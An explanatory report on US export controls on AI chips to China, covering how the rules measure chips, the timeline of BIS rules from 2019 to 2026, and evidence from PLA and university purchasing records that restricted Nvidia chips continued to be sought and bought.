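# Chinese Military Access to AI Chips, Huawei's Ascend Programme and the Effectiveness of US Export Controls

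## What the controls restrict and how to judge whether they work

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and of the equipment for making those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions. They affect Nvidia, the Californian company whose chips dominate the market, more than any other seller. The main Chinese companies involved are Huawei, which designs a rival line of AI chips called Ascend, and SMIC, the contract manufacturer that makes their silicon. American officials have defended the policy mainly by saying they expect China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to use the chips in weapons design, intelligence and command.

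Analysts disagree about whether the export controls have worked, partly because they define success differently. Some look at the chips the PLA still obtains, some at China's total computing power, and some at how well Huawei is doing. These measures can lead to different conclusions.

### What an AI chip is

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for one kind of arithmetic, multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results. Nvidia's are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for video games. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPUs suit AI because the core operations of AI reduce to this arithmetic, and a GPU does thousands of such steps at once while an ordinary processor does a few.

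A finished AI chip is a package of several parts. A logic die, which is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, does the arithmetic. The machines that print circuits can only cover a limited area at a time, which limits the size of a die, so since 2024 Nvidia has joined two dies in its largest chips. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the logic hold the model's numbers and feed them to it. Memory has fallen behind arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's datacentre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Fast links between chips let many of them work on one job.

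The number of chips a user needs depends on the job. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers it consists of, as it processes a very large amount of text. A common rule of thumb is that this takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2022, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and in practice reaches perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, the training would take close to 500 years on a single H100 and about five weeks on 5,000 of them, if they are well connected.

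Once the model is trained, the hardware needed to run it depends on how heavily it is used. Stored at one byte per parameter, the model takes up 100 gigabytes, which is too much for one H100 but fits easily in a standard server with eight. Serving millions of customers takes many of these servers, but a military laboratory that has downloaded a finished model to use on its own data may need only one.

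Nvidia's lead depends less on raw speed than its reputation suggests. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's best chip of 2017 was 5.1 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as the best from its American rival AMD, but by 2025 AMD's best was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's. Most customers have stayed with Nvidia anyway, largely because of CUDA, its platform for programming its chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues judge that CUDA is still more efficient, more widely used and better supported by other developers than AMD's and Intel's software. A Chinese laboratory that switches from Nvidia to Huawei also has to give up CUDA.

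### How a licence control works

US export law gives each controlled good a number. AI chips have had the number 3A090 since October 2022, and computers containing them 4A090. Before shipping them, a company checks the number against the destination, the buyer and the intended use, and applies to BIS if the rules require a licence. The requirement still applies after the goods leave the United States, so it covers re-exports from third countries and transfers between companies inside China as well as the original sale.

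A licence requirement is not a ban, and how much it restricts exports depends mostly on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant persuades them to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they have no default answer. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that began the present policy, set a presumption of denial for most applications to send AI chips to China. It set case-by-case review for chipmaking goods going to factories in China that belong to American or allied companies. BIS can therefore change what China may buy by changing the review policy, without removing any goods from the control list. It did this in January 2026, when it moved chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review.

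The controls restrict four different things, which people often confuse. The chip controls cover finished processors above certain speeds. In December 2024, BIS added separate controls on HBM sold by itself. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that memory already packaged with a logic die falls under the chip limits instead. They add that exports of HBM2, an eight-year-old standard, generally seem to remain legal, while later generations need a licence. The memory controls therefore affect Huawei and other Chinese chip designers, but hardly affect Chinese companies that buy finished chips from Nvidia.

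Controls on chipmaking tools cover the machines used to produce advanced logic and memory chips, and the work of American citizens and companies who support such production in China. These controls take years to affect how many Ascend chips SMIC can make.

BIS restricts named buyers through the Entity List, a register of organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence, whatever they say the goods are for. *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* (2023), a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes three rules that BIS issued on one day in October 2023. One covered AI chips, one covered chipmaking equipment, and the third added developers of AI chips to the Entity List.

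The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had a list of Chinese military buyers, and its October 2022 rule tightened the terms for 28 organisations that it had listed between 2015 and 2021. Four of them ran supercomputers that officials believed China was using for nuclear weapons work, and five were building the next generation of supercomputers and had military ties. But China has a policy of military-civil fusion, under which the state removes barriers between civilian companies and the defence industry. BIS argued that this makes it harder to tell which goods are meant for a forbidden use, and so weakens any rule that depends on the seller knowing. By that reasoning, keeping chips from the PLA requires restricting sales to the whole country. The drawback is that this treats every civilian buyer in China, including hospitals and game studios, as a possible front for the military.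 The reasoning is also hard to reconcile with any later decision to sell to Chinese companies on a promise of civilian use.

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to chips made abroad. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made in Taiwan, and without the rule a Chinese designer could in principle order its own chips from the same factories. The rule brings a foreign-made good under US law if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant with a major component that is itself such a product. Nearly every advanced chip meets this description, because advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American machines and design software. A Taiwanese factory that makes a chip above the limits for a Chinese customer therefore needs a licence from Washington.

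The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the rule to apply by company as well as by country. It now covers chips for any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. BIS was worried about Chinese companies setting up servers abroad and training their models there.

The controls are vulnerable because a customer can mislead the factory by misdescribing a design or ordering through a front company. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shifted the burden of proof. A factory making an advanced logic chip must now presume that it is a controlled AI chip. One way to rebut the presumption is for an approved designer to vouch for the chip's speed. Another is for the factory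 or an approved packaging company to attest that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

### How the rules measure a chip

BIS needed a number that separates an AI chip from the processor in a laptop. It uses total processing performance, or TPP. In the legal text TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. The "twice" is there because each step counts as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Manufacturers' data sheets already count both, so in practice:

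TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 624 × 8 = 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800 at which a chip needs a licence on speed alone. The A100 performs half as many 16-bit operations, 312 trillion a second, which gives the same TPP (312 × 16 = 4,992). Because the formula multiplies by bit length, a seller gains nothing by quoting one precision over another, and where the results differ, the rule uses the highest. The rule also ignores sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and lets manufacturers advertise double the speed.

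Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for the Chinese market, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, less than half of the A100's. The H20 also falls outside the lower tier of control, which begins at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) of 1.6 or more, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more. The H20's die measures about 814 square millimetres, which makes its density 2.9. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 limit, and its density is about 10% below the 3.2 limit. The density limits exist because a buyer could otherwise wire together many small chips, each slow enough to be legal.

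Analysts mostly count a country's chips in H100-equivalents, or H100e, meaning the number of H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed. An H100 does 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. An A100 is therefore about 0.32 H100e and an H20 about 0.15. Legal thresholds can be converted in the same way. The November 2026 rule on remote access, which means using chips in another country over a network, applies to data centres that give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP in aggregate, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

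H100e measures only arithmetic speed. The H200 counts as exactly one because it is as fast as the H100, although it has more and faster memory. The H20 counts as 0.15, but it has more memory than an H100, which makes it considerably better at answering users' queries than that figure implies. The measure also ignores networking, so ten thousand smuggled chips scattered over dozens of sites count the same as ten thousand in one hall, although only the chips in the hall can readily train a large model together. Because it ignores software, it overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, which reach a smaller share of their theoretical speed because programmers have less mature tools for them. The count also depends on the numerical precision used. Nvidia's B300 of 2025 is worth 3.5 H100s by TPP, which takes the chip's best figure, at 4 bits, but about 2.5 or slightly less at 8 bits, so two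 honest estimates of the same stock of chips can differ for this reason alone.

### The main rules, 2019 to 2026

- May 2019: BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List.
- May and August 2020: BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei.
- December 2020: BIS puts SMIC on the Entity List.
- 7 October 2022: BIS issues the first controls on AI chips and advanced chipmaking for China as a whole. A chip needs a licence if it exceeds limits on both speed and links.
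- 17 October 2023: BIS drops the limit on links, adds performance density, and covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.
- 2 December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools.
- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and the most advanced closed models.
- 16 January 2025: BIS requires chip factories to presume that advanced logic chips are AI chips.
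- April 2025: The government informs Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence for China.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves H200-class chips for China to case-by-case review.
- 19 November 2026: BIS requires licences for data centres abroad that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power, adds a licence requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

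### What the government said it wanted

The rules state several aims, and the emphasis among them has shifted. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security listed military modernisation first, giving nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare and faster command decisions as examples, followed by intelligence work and the surveillance of citizens. It was equally explicit that the controls were meant to limit Chinese chipmaking, because it considered China's ability to make advanced chips at home contrary to American interests.

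A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated both aims and qualified them, saying it had sought "not to undercut U.S. technology leadership or unduly interfere with commercial trade". The same document records an objection from a member of Congress, who passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American sellers. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that disadvantage only American companies and intended to keep the rules focused. It gave no figure for how much lost trade would be too much.

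By January 2026 the goal was much looser than it had been in 2022. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified sales of the H200 by the need to secure American leadership in AI. It attached conditions intended to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's own capabilities or supply, a goal that would be met even if China had four-fifths of America's computing power.

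Ten months on, restriction was back. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), officials wrote that they wanted to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips abroad, because such models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Yet the press release that went with the rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also committed the government to promoting American technology around the world. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

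None of these texts lists holding back China's civilian economy as a goal. Morrison Foerster nonetheless read all the controls since 2022 as an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, "for military and civilian purposes". Given the military-civil fusion argument, it is hard to see how the controls could limit military use without also limiting civilian use.

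### Four tests

The stated aims raise four questions that need separate answers. Do the controls keep AI chips from China's armed forces? Do they limit China's total computing power? Do they hold back Chinese chipmaking? And how much do they harm the United States and its allies? Each question is also one of degree, because a control may stop an activity, only make it slower and more expensive, or encourage what it was meant to prevent.

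The military test is the hardest to pass, because the military can need so few chips. Suppose, for illustration, that controls cut China's stock from 2 million H100e to 1 million. That would be a large success in terms of total computing power, but a PLA institute that wants ten servers to run a finished model needs only 80 chips, or 0.008% of the remaining stock, and a single smuggler could supply them. The evidence on military access consists of purchasing records, company documents and court cases, and it is far easier to prove from these that chips got through than that they did not.

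Judging the controls by China's total computing power requires adding up the chips it has bought legally, smuggled, made at home and rented abroad, then guessing what the total would have been without the controls. Comparisons of the best single chips on sale don't measure how many chips of any kind China has. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the fastest Nvidia chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the fastest one Nvidia could export under the 2025 rules, and that approval of the H200 cuts the ratio to 3.54. Both figures rest on their assumption that the controls hold and that no seller outside US jurisdiction offers a comparable chip.

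Under the original rule of October 2022 the same calculation also gives 3.54, which shows that a policy can cost little yet do little to restrict China's computing power. Nvidia slowed the links on its chips to get under the limit, kept nearly all of their arithmetic speed, and went on selling to China for another year. The rule therefore did little harm to Nvidia's revenue or to its Chinese customers.

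Del Sozzo and colleagues argue from history that export controls give rivals a strong incentive to develop substitutes, and that a performance gap created this way is unlikely to last long. Britain banned exports of textile machinery during the industrial revolution, and the technology reached the United States and continental Europe anyway. This precedent is a good reason not to expect a permanent lead. It is weaker evidence against a policy meant only to delay rivals by a few years, and officials who expect AI to change quickly may value that delay highly.

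The sharpest conflict is between limiting China's computing power and limiting its chipmaking. Every Nvidia chip that goes to China adds to the country's computing power now, but it may also take a customer from Huawei, and with it some of the revenue and programming effort that would improve the next Ascend. Supporters of sales emphasise the second effect and opponents the first. Which side is right depends largely on what limits Huawei's sales. If SMIC's factories and the supply of memory already cap its output, Huawei can sell everything it makes, and Nvidia's chips add to China's supply without replacing Huawei's. If Huawei has chips it cannot sell, Nvidia's sales displace them.

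## Nvidia chips in Chinese military purchasing records

Much of the public evidence on whether AI chips reach the PLA comes from the PLA's own notices. Chinese military units, like other public bodies in China, advertise many of their purchases online. They usually publish a tender, which invites suppliers to bid, and later an award notice with the winner and the price. Chips that American rules are meant to keep from the PLA are legal to buy and sell in mainland China, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2024), so military units publish notices for these too.

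### Military purchases before the controls

In 2022, before the October export controls, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used these notices to study 24 contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020. It identified 97 AI chips, nearly all of them American designs from Nvidia, Xilinx (now part of AMD), Intel or Microsemi. It found no orders for high-end AI chips designed by Huawei or four other Chinese companies. The sample is tiny, but suppliers had little reason to hide anything at the time. None of the seven companies that sold the American chips was on a US blacklist, and CSET thought it likely that none of the sales needed an export licence from any government.

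CSET doubted that rules aimed at particular buyers could change this. The PLA bought through intermediaries that American officials had trouble tracking, and it often bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies that used American chips. CSET suggested basing controls on chips' technical features instead. It also warned that a complete embargo on chip exports to China would alienate American partners and endanger the US chip industry. Because the October 2022 controls apply to the whole country, later purchasing records show how the PLA responded to a policy much broader than a blacklist.

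### What WireScreen counted

The largest study of these records, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), came out in June 2026. It analyses more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records from 2019 through 2025, of which more than 540 name a specific chip model. It also examines 20 purchases in detail and traces 374 supplier firms behind the transactions. John Costello is a former senior official at the White House Office of the National Cyber Director who now works for WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses.

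The buyers came from nearly every branch of the armed forces. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) adds that they included units working on simulated nuclear explosions, cyberattacks and war games. The largest buyer among the branches was the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare, reconnaissance and domestic surveillance.

WireScreen's announcement of the study, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reports that Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Each chip had a different legal status, so the sum of these counts does not measure evasion of the controls.

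Nvidia could sell the A100 to most Chinese customers without a licence until October 2022, so some of the 177 records may describe purchases that broke no rule. The A800 is an A100 with slower links to meet the 2022 limits. WireScreen dates the 70 A800 records to the year or so in which Nvidia could legally export the chip to China, although buyers on the Entity List needed a licence even then. The H100 records are stronger evidence that rules were broken, because the chip reached the market in late 2022, just as the controls took effect, and the PLA was never able to buy it freely. H100s and H800s continued to appear in records after BIS tightened the rules in October 2023.

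The four counts add up to 322, so at least 218 of the 540 records name only other models, some of which may never have needed a licence for China.

### A supercomputer cluster and a password cracker

The biggest contract in the study is for a cluster of 474 servers at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military academy that also builds supercomputers. NUDT, which has been on the Entity List since 2015, awarded it to Digital China for 395.99 million yuan (about $55 million). Digital China is a large IT distributor listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange, and the award suggests that the PLA's suppliers include major public companies as well as obscure firms.

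WireScreen did not name the cluster's chips or the date of the award in its announcement, but the price gives a rough idea of what NUDT could have bought. The average node cost about 835,000 yuan. *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters investigation, found Chinese universities paying about 257,000 yuan for an H100 and 86,000 for an A100 in 2026. At those prices, eight H100s would cost more than 2 million yuan, far above the price of a whole node, while eight A100s would cost about 690,000. If every node held eight A100s, the cluster would have 3,792 of them, or about 1,200 H100e, and could train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in about five months. This is a generous guess, since prices in the year of the award may have been quite different, some nodes may have no accelerators,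 and NUDT has also designed its own chips.

A much smaller purchase gives a clearer idea of what the chips were for. In January 2024 a Beijing-based unit of the Cyberspace Force asked for four servers with A100 chips and required them to support hashcat, a widely used password-cracking program. Computer systems generally store passwords as hashes, strings of characters that are easy to compute from a password but very hard to reverse. Hashcat guesses passwords, computes the hash of each guess and looks for a match. Against the weakest kinds of hash, one or two modern GPUs can make 100 billion guesses a second, enough to try all of the roughly 6.6 × 10¹⁵ possible passwords of eight keyboard characters in about 18 hours. Each guess is independent, so the work divides easily among chips.

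Costello told The New York Times that the unit most likely wanted to break into password-protected accounts and might also train an AI system to do hacking. Password cracking doesn't need an AI chip, since the program hashcat runs very well on gaming cards, so controls on the A100 could make it less convenient but couldn't prevent it. The request does show that an operational unit, and not only an academy, was looking for restricted chips more than a year after the A100 ban. WireScreen found another cyber unit that bought A100s and A800s in 2023 together with security equipment from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Juniper. WireScreen thinks the unit was building a range for practising attacks on networks, which is plausible because a practice target needs the same equipment as a real one.

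### Shell suppliers and Chinese-brand servers

Some of the 374 supplier firms are national companies that are decades old. Others have a single employee and, as far as WireScreen could tell, do nothing except bid for contracts from one buyer on the Entity List. WireScreen describes a 64-fold increase in a firm's capital, a switch from food trading to GPU distribution within a day, and changes of ownership timed to purchasing cycles. A new company is useful to a military buyer because an exporter who checks customers against the Entity List won't find a firm that registered last month.

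Chips can also disappear into a larger order. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing that awarded a 2.56 million yuan construction contract in late 2022 to a telecoms design institute. The contract required the builder to supply four Nvidia workstations as well. (The Wire China, a magazine, has the same founder as WireScreen and relies heavily on its data, so its reporting is not independent confirmation.)

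Military buyers often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from Sugon or Inspur, Chinese brands that the PLA approves. These purchases satisfy the pressure to buy Chinese because they count on paper as Chinese servers, even though the AI chips are American. They also make the records harder to interpret, because a tender that requires a domestic server does not necessarily require a domestic chip.

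Some suppliers are publicly listed as Nvidia partners. The Wire China compared Nvidia's directory of partners in China, which lists more than 120 firms, with purchasing records since 2022. At least 23 partners had won bids from Entity List organisations, subsidiaries of sanctioned defence contractors or buyers whose names officials had concealed. The records don't show that every deal included Nvidia products. One partner, Shandong Yiran, said that none of its military sales did and that its agreements barred it from selling Nvidia products to blacklisted customers. Nvidia said that joining its partner network does not mean a company receives products from Nvidia.

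### The affiliates rule

A listed organisation can also buy through its subsidiaries. Before 29 September 2025, the Entity List covered an organisation's branches but did not automatically cover separate companies it owned. BIS issued the affiliates rule that day to close this gap. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company owned 50% or more by listed parties, counting indirect stakes and adding together the stakes of several listed owners. If one listed firm owned 30% of a supplier and another owned 25%, the rule would cover the supplier because their combined stake would be 55%.

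The rule was in force for only six weeks before BIS suspended it, from 10 November 2025 through 9 November 2026, as part of a trade deal with China. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) pointed out that the rule would return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension or withdrew the rule. Anyone dealing with a listed organisation's subsidiary needs to check whether BIS did either.

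The affiliates rule matters less for the chips in this section, because an A100 or H100 needs a licence for any buyer in China, whoever owns the buyer. It matters more for goods that other Chinese companies can receive without a licence, such as Nvidia's less powerful products, and for H200 applications, where a listed owner would make approval much less likely. The rule depends entirely on ownership, so it would not cover a one-employee firm that bids to supply a PLA unit but belongs to a private individual.

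### Requests from 2024 to 2026

Military buyers were still seeking American chips long after they'd had time to find alternatives. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) describes two notices from the logistics department of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA. In July 2024 the department announced plans to buy servers with four H100s to train large models. In January 2025 it sought a server with eight H100s and insisted on "genuine licensed products". Burgiss works for Exovera, another company that sells access to such records.

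*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026), by McFaul and Bresnick of CSET, reports hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory requested sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, using DeepSeek and Alibaba models with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the models take up about 204 gigabytes of memory, and sixteen H100s have 1,280, so the laboratory presumably planned to train the models further on its own data or run many copies.

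Two months later another buyer asked for a server with Nvidia H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". McFaul and Bresnick suggest that this could be used to model weapons, among many other tasks. The request shows that the PLA was interested in a chip that BIS considered weak enough to export to civilians until April 2025.

### Universities with military ties

Universities come up more often than military units in recent reports, and the evidence that the universities bought chips is often stronger. Most attention has gone to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close links to the defence industry. All seven are on the Entity List.

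In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs With Ties to Military* identified at least seven military-linked universities seeking access to H200s. The quantities were small, often a single server with eight chips. Bloomberg could not tell whether any had succeeded, and it found no evidence that anyone had violated US export controls.

By November there was a completed purchase to report. Baptista found that Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, had bought two H200s in October 2026 through a local company, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology. The university does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. Its management school made the purchase, which is a useful warning against assuming that every chip at such a university goes into missile design. Baptista reviewed 26 purchasing and corporate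 records from 2026, including several other purchases of restricted chips:

| Buyer | Chips bought in 2026 | Total price (yuan) | Price per chip (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 H200 | 874,700 | 437,350 |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100 | 769,800 | 256,600 |
| Beihang University | 4 A800 | 489,000 | 122,250 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100 | 344,000 | 86,000 |

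Beihang, which works on military aviation and space, is also one of the Seven Sons. It had already bought a workstation with four A100s in March, and the Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons, bought a machine with eight in July 2025. Both machines came from the American manufacturer Super Micro, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*, which cites Reuters. On 19 November 2026, Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* cited a CNN finding that at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years. Two with known military ties had done so within the previous few months.

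*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, covers a wider group of buyers. It counted at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), in contracts of Chinese universities and research institutes between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. Sellers often included the chips in large orders covering many products. C4ADS says most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry, but some of its examples are weak. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards for remote control at a container terminal. Its tie to the military is that it has supplied a ship design institute belonging to a state defence company, and it had not yet awarded the contract for the chips. C4ADS thinks its count is almost certainly too low because it includes only chips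 that the documents explicitly mention.

Purchases by the Seven Sons are hard to classify as military or civilian, because the universities are not military academies and purchasing records rarely show which project a computer is for. According to The Wire China, 26% of the Northwestern Polytechnical graduates who found jobs in 2019 went to defence contractors, as did 13% of those from the Harbin Institute of Technology. A Beihang graduate told the magazine that military contracts made up a small part of the university's work and compared it to American universities with Pentagon funding. But a 2025 CSET study found that the Seven Sons were among the organisations that won the most AI-related contracts from the PLA, so work done on their computers can end up in military systems even when the buyer is a civilian department.

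### Did the chips arrive?

Most of these documents do not show whether the chips were delivered. The records in Costello's study show suppliers agreeing to provide chips on the military's terms, but none documents the handover. They therefore cannot prove what Costello told The New York Times, that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. WireScreen was more careful in an analysis published four weeks later. It examined 54 purchases of AI hardware at Tsinghua University, some of them for A100s and H100s, and drew no conclusion about whether individual deliveries took place (WireScreen, 2026).

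Many of the chips probably still arrived. Chinese law requires public buyers to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner, Baptista notes. Burgiss found that Tsinghua signed a contract in 2024 for H800s to be delivered within ten working days. A seller would be unlikely to agree to that without stock nearby. Several blacklisted institutions say on their own websites that they use older Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg. The US government has also acted on at least one such case. Sitonholy, a Tianjin company that was then an Nvidia partner, won a contract in 2022 to supply accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit. In 2024 the Commerce Department sanctioned the company for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation.

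A chip that reached a Chinese buyer wasn't necessarily smuggled. In IT Brew's *Chinese universities bought banned AI chips* (2024), the AI adviser Neil Sahota suggested that universities may have got their chips before the ban took effect. Dealers could also have imported A100s legally before October 2022, or A800s before October 2023, and sold them years later. Selling them to a university on the Entity List would still have required a licence, but the chips would have entered China legally. Old stock could reasonably explain many of the A100s, but it is a poor explanation for H100s. The H200s at Northwestern Polytechnical must have come from smugglers or from someone who resold chips that BIS had licensed for another customer.

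The full extent of the PLA's purchases is unknown because it does not publish the secret ones, which may well include the most important. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess from their documents how widely the PLA uses American chips. WireScreen has a commercial interest in showing that its data reveals hidden networks, which is a reason to be wary of how it describes its findings. There is less reason to doubt that the notices exist, because Reuters, Bloomberg, CSET and C4ADS all found similar ones.

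### What the controls cost the buyers

The same records contain evidence that the controls hindered the PLA. WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages among suppliers. The clearest case is the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, one of the Cyberspace Force's main research institutes, which the United States blacklisted in 2019 for developing military supercomputers. The institute appeared to have more trouble getting chips after the 2022 and 2023 rules. Some of its requests for American AI technology did not lead to a purchase, and it had to reissue them in a different form.

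Military buyers responded by lowering some of their technical requirements, using new kinds of intermediaries and, increasingly, renting computing time in commercial data centres. Costello estimates that they took about a year to adapt. He thinks the controls made acquisition harder at every stage, but no one has published an average delay or markup for military purchases, so it is unclear how much harder.

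The age of the chips is another sign of friction. When Beihang bought A100s in March 2026, the design was almost six years old. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, is roughly eight times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. The buyers either had little choice or found old chips good enough, as they often would be for adapting a finished model to a military task. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics told Bloomberg that one eight-chip H200 server is enough to adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model (one anyone can download) for autonomous weapons or cyber operations.

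The records show only scattered purchases of a few dozen chips, which could mean that the controls cut military purchases sharply, that the PLA never wanted many American chips, or that it made its large purchases in secret. The small quantities are therefore not proof that the controls work.

### Huang's claim that the PLA cannot rely on American chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the concern is exaggerated because the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, given the security risk, and China does not need Nvidia to build up its military. After the WireScreen study, an Nvidia spokesperson called the idea that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" silly and said that China had millions more domestic chips than its armed forces needed. The company also said that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than appear in the military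 records.

Some evidence supports Huang. Chinese regulations encourage the armed forces to use home-grown technology, and McFaul and Bresnick found that many of the PLA documents in their collection require it. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, found that the PLA had awarded contracts to companies whose systems run on Huawei's AI chips, and that the chips were a key selling point. This is a change from 2020, when CSET found no military orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. It is unclear how common such demands have become, because McFaul and Bresnick give no figure beyond "many", and neither they nor WireScreen's announcement gives a count of the tenders that name Ascend. Even an accurate count of demands for Chinese servers would overstate the move to Chinese chips, because buyers often put Nvidia chips in those servers.

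The purchasing records show that the PLA is interested in American chips. Its units asked for them by name hundreds of times, including in 2025, when Huawei's Ascend was available. The comparison with systems of 100,000 chips does little to support Nvidia's case, because it applies to training the largest models from scratch. If the NUDT cluster contains Nvidia chips, the figure of "a few dozen" is also wrong by a wide margin.

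Huang's argument is stronger if it is about strict reliance, because a cautious commander would not want a weapon or command system to depend on parts from an enemy who could cut off the supply or might have tampered with them. Research need not create this dependence. A laboratory can use H100s to simulate radar signatures or fine-tune a language model, and the armed forces can later run the finished software on Huawei's chips. Most of the purchases whose purpose is known, such as those for electromagnetic modelling and the cyberattack practice range, are of this kind.

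## Military use of commercial AI models and rented computing power in China

The PLA can benefit from American chips without buying any. A civilian laboratory can train a model on Nvidia chips, and a military unit can then run it on whatever hardware the unit has. A unit can also rent time on Nvidia chips in a Chinese company's data centre. A search of purchasing records for Nvidia's product names misses much of this activity.

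### CSET's study of 9,000 requests

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) give the widest view of what the PLA wants from AI. Their CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, which also translated them, then read a large subset themselves. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and left most requests for robots, chips and satellites to later studies.

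Many of the requests were for decision-support software, which gathers sensor data, intelligence and news and helps a commander choose what to do. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA values this software partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgement. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for systems to pick out ships and submarines from satellite and sonar data, which could matter greatly in a war over Taiwan. The PLA also wanted a deepfake system for psychological warfare, with a library of source material in at least ten languages.

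Most of the budgets were small, and the deadlines were often only three to six months away. None of the requests was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues interpret many of the requests as experiments, and suspect the PLA doesn't expect much from any single one.

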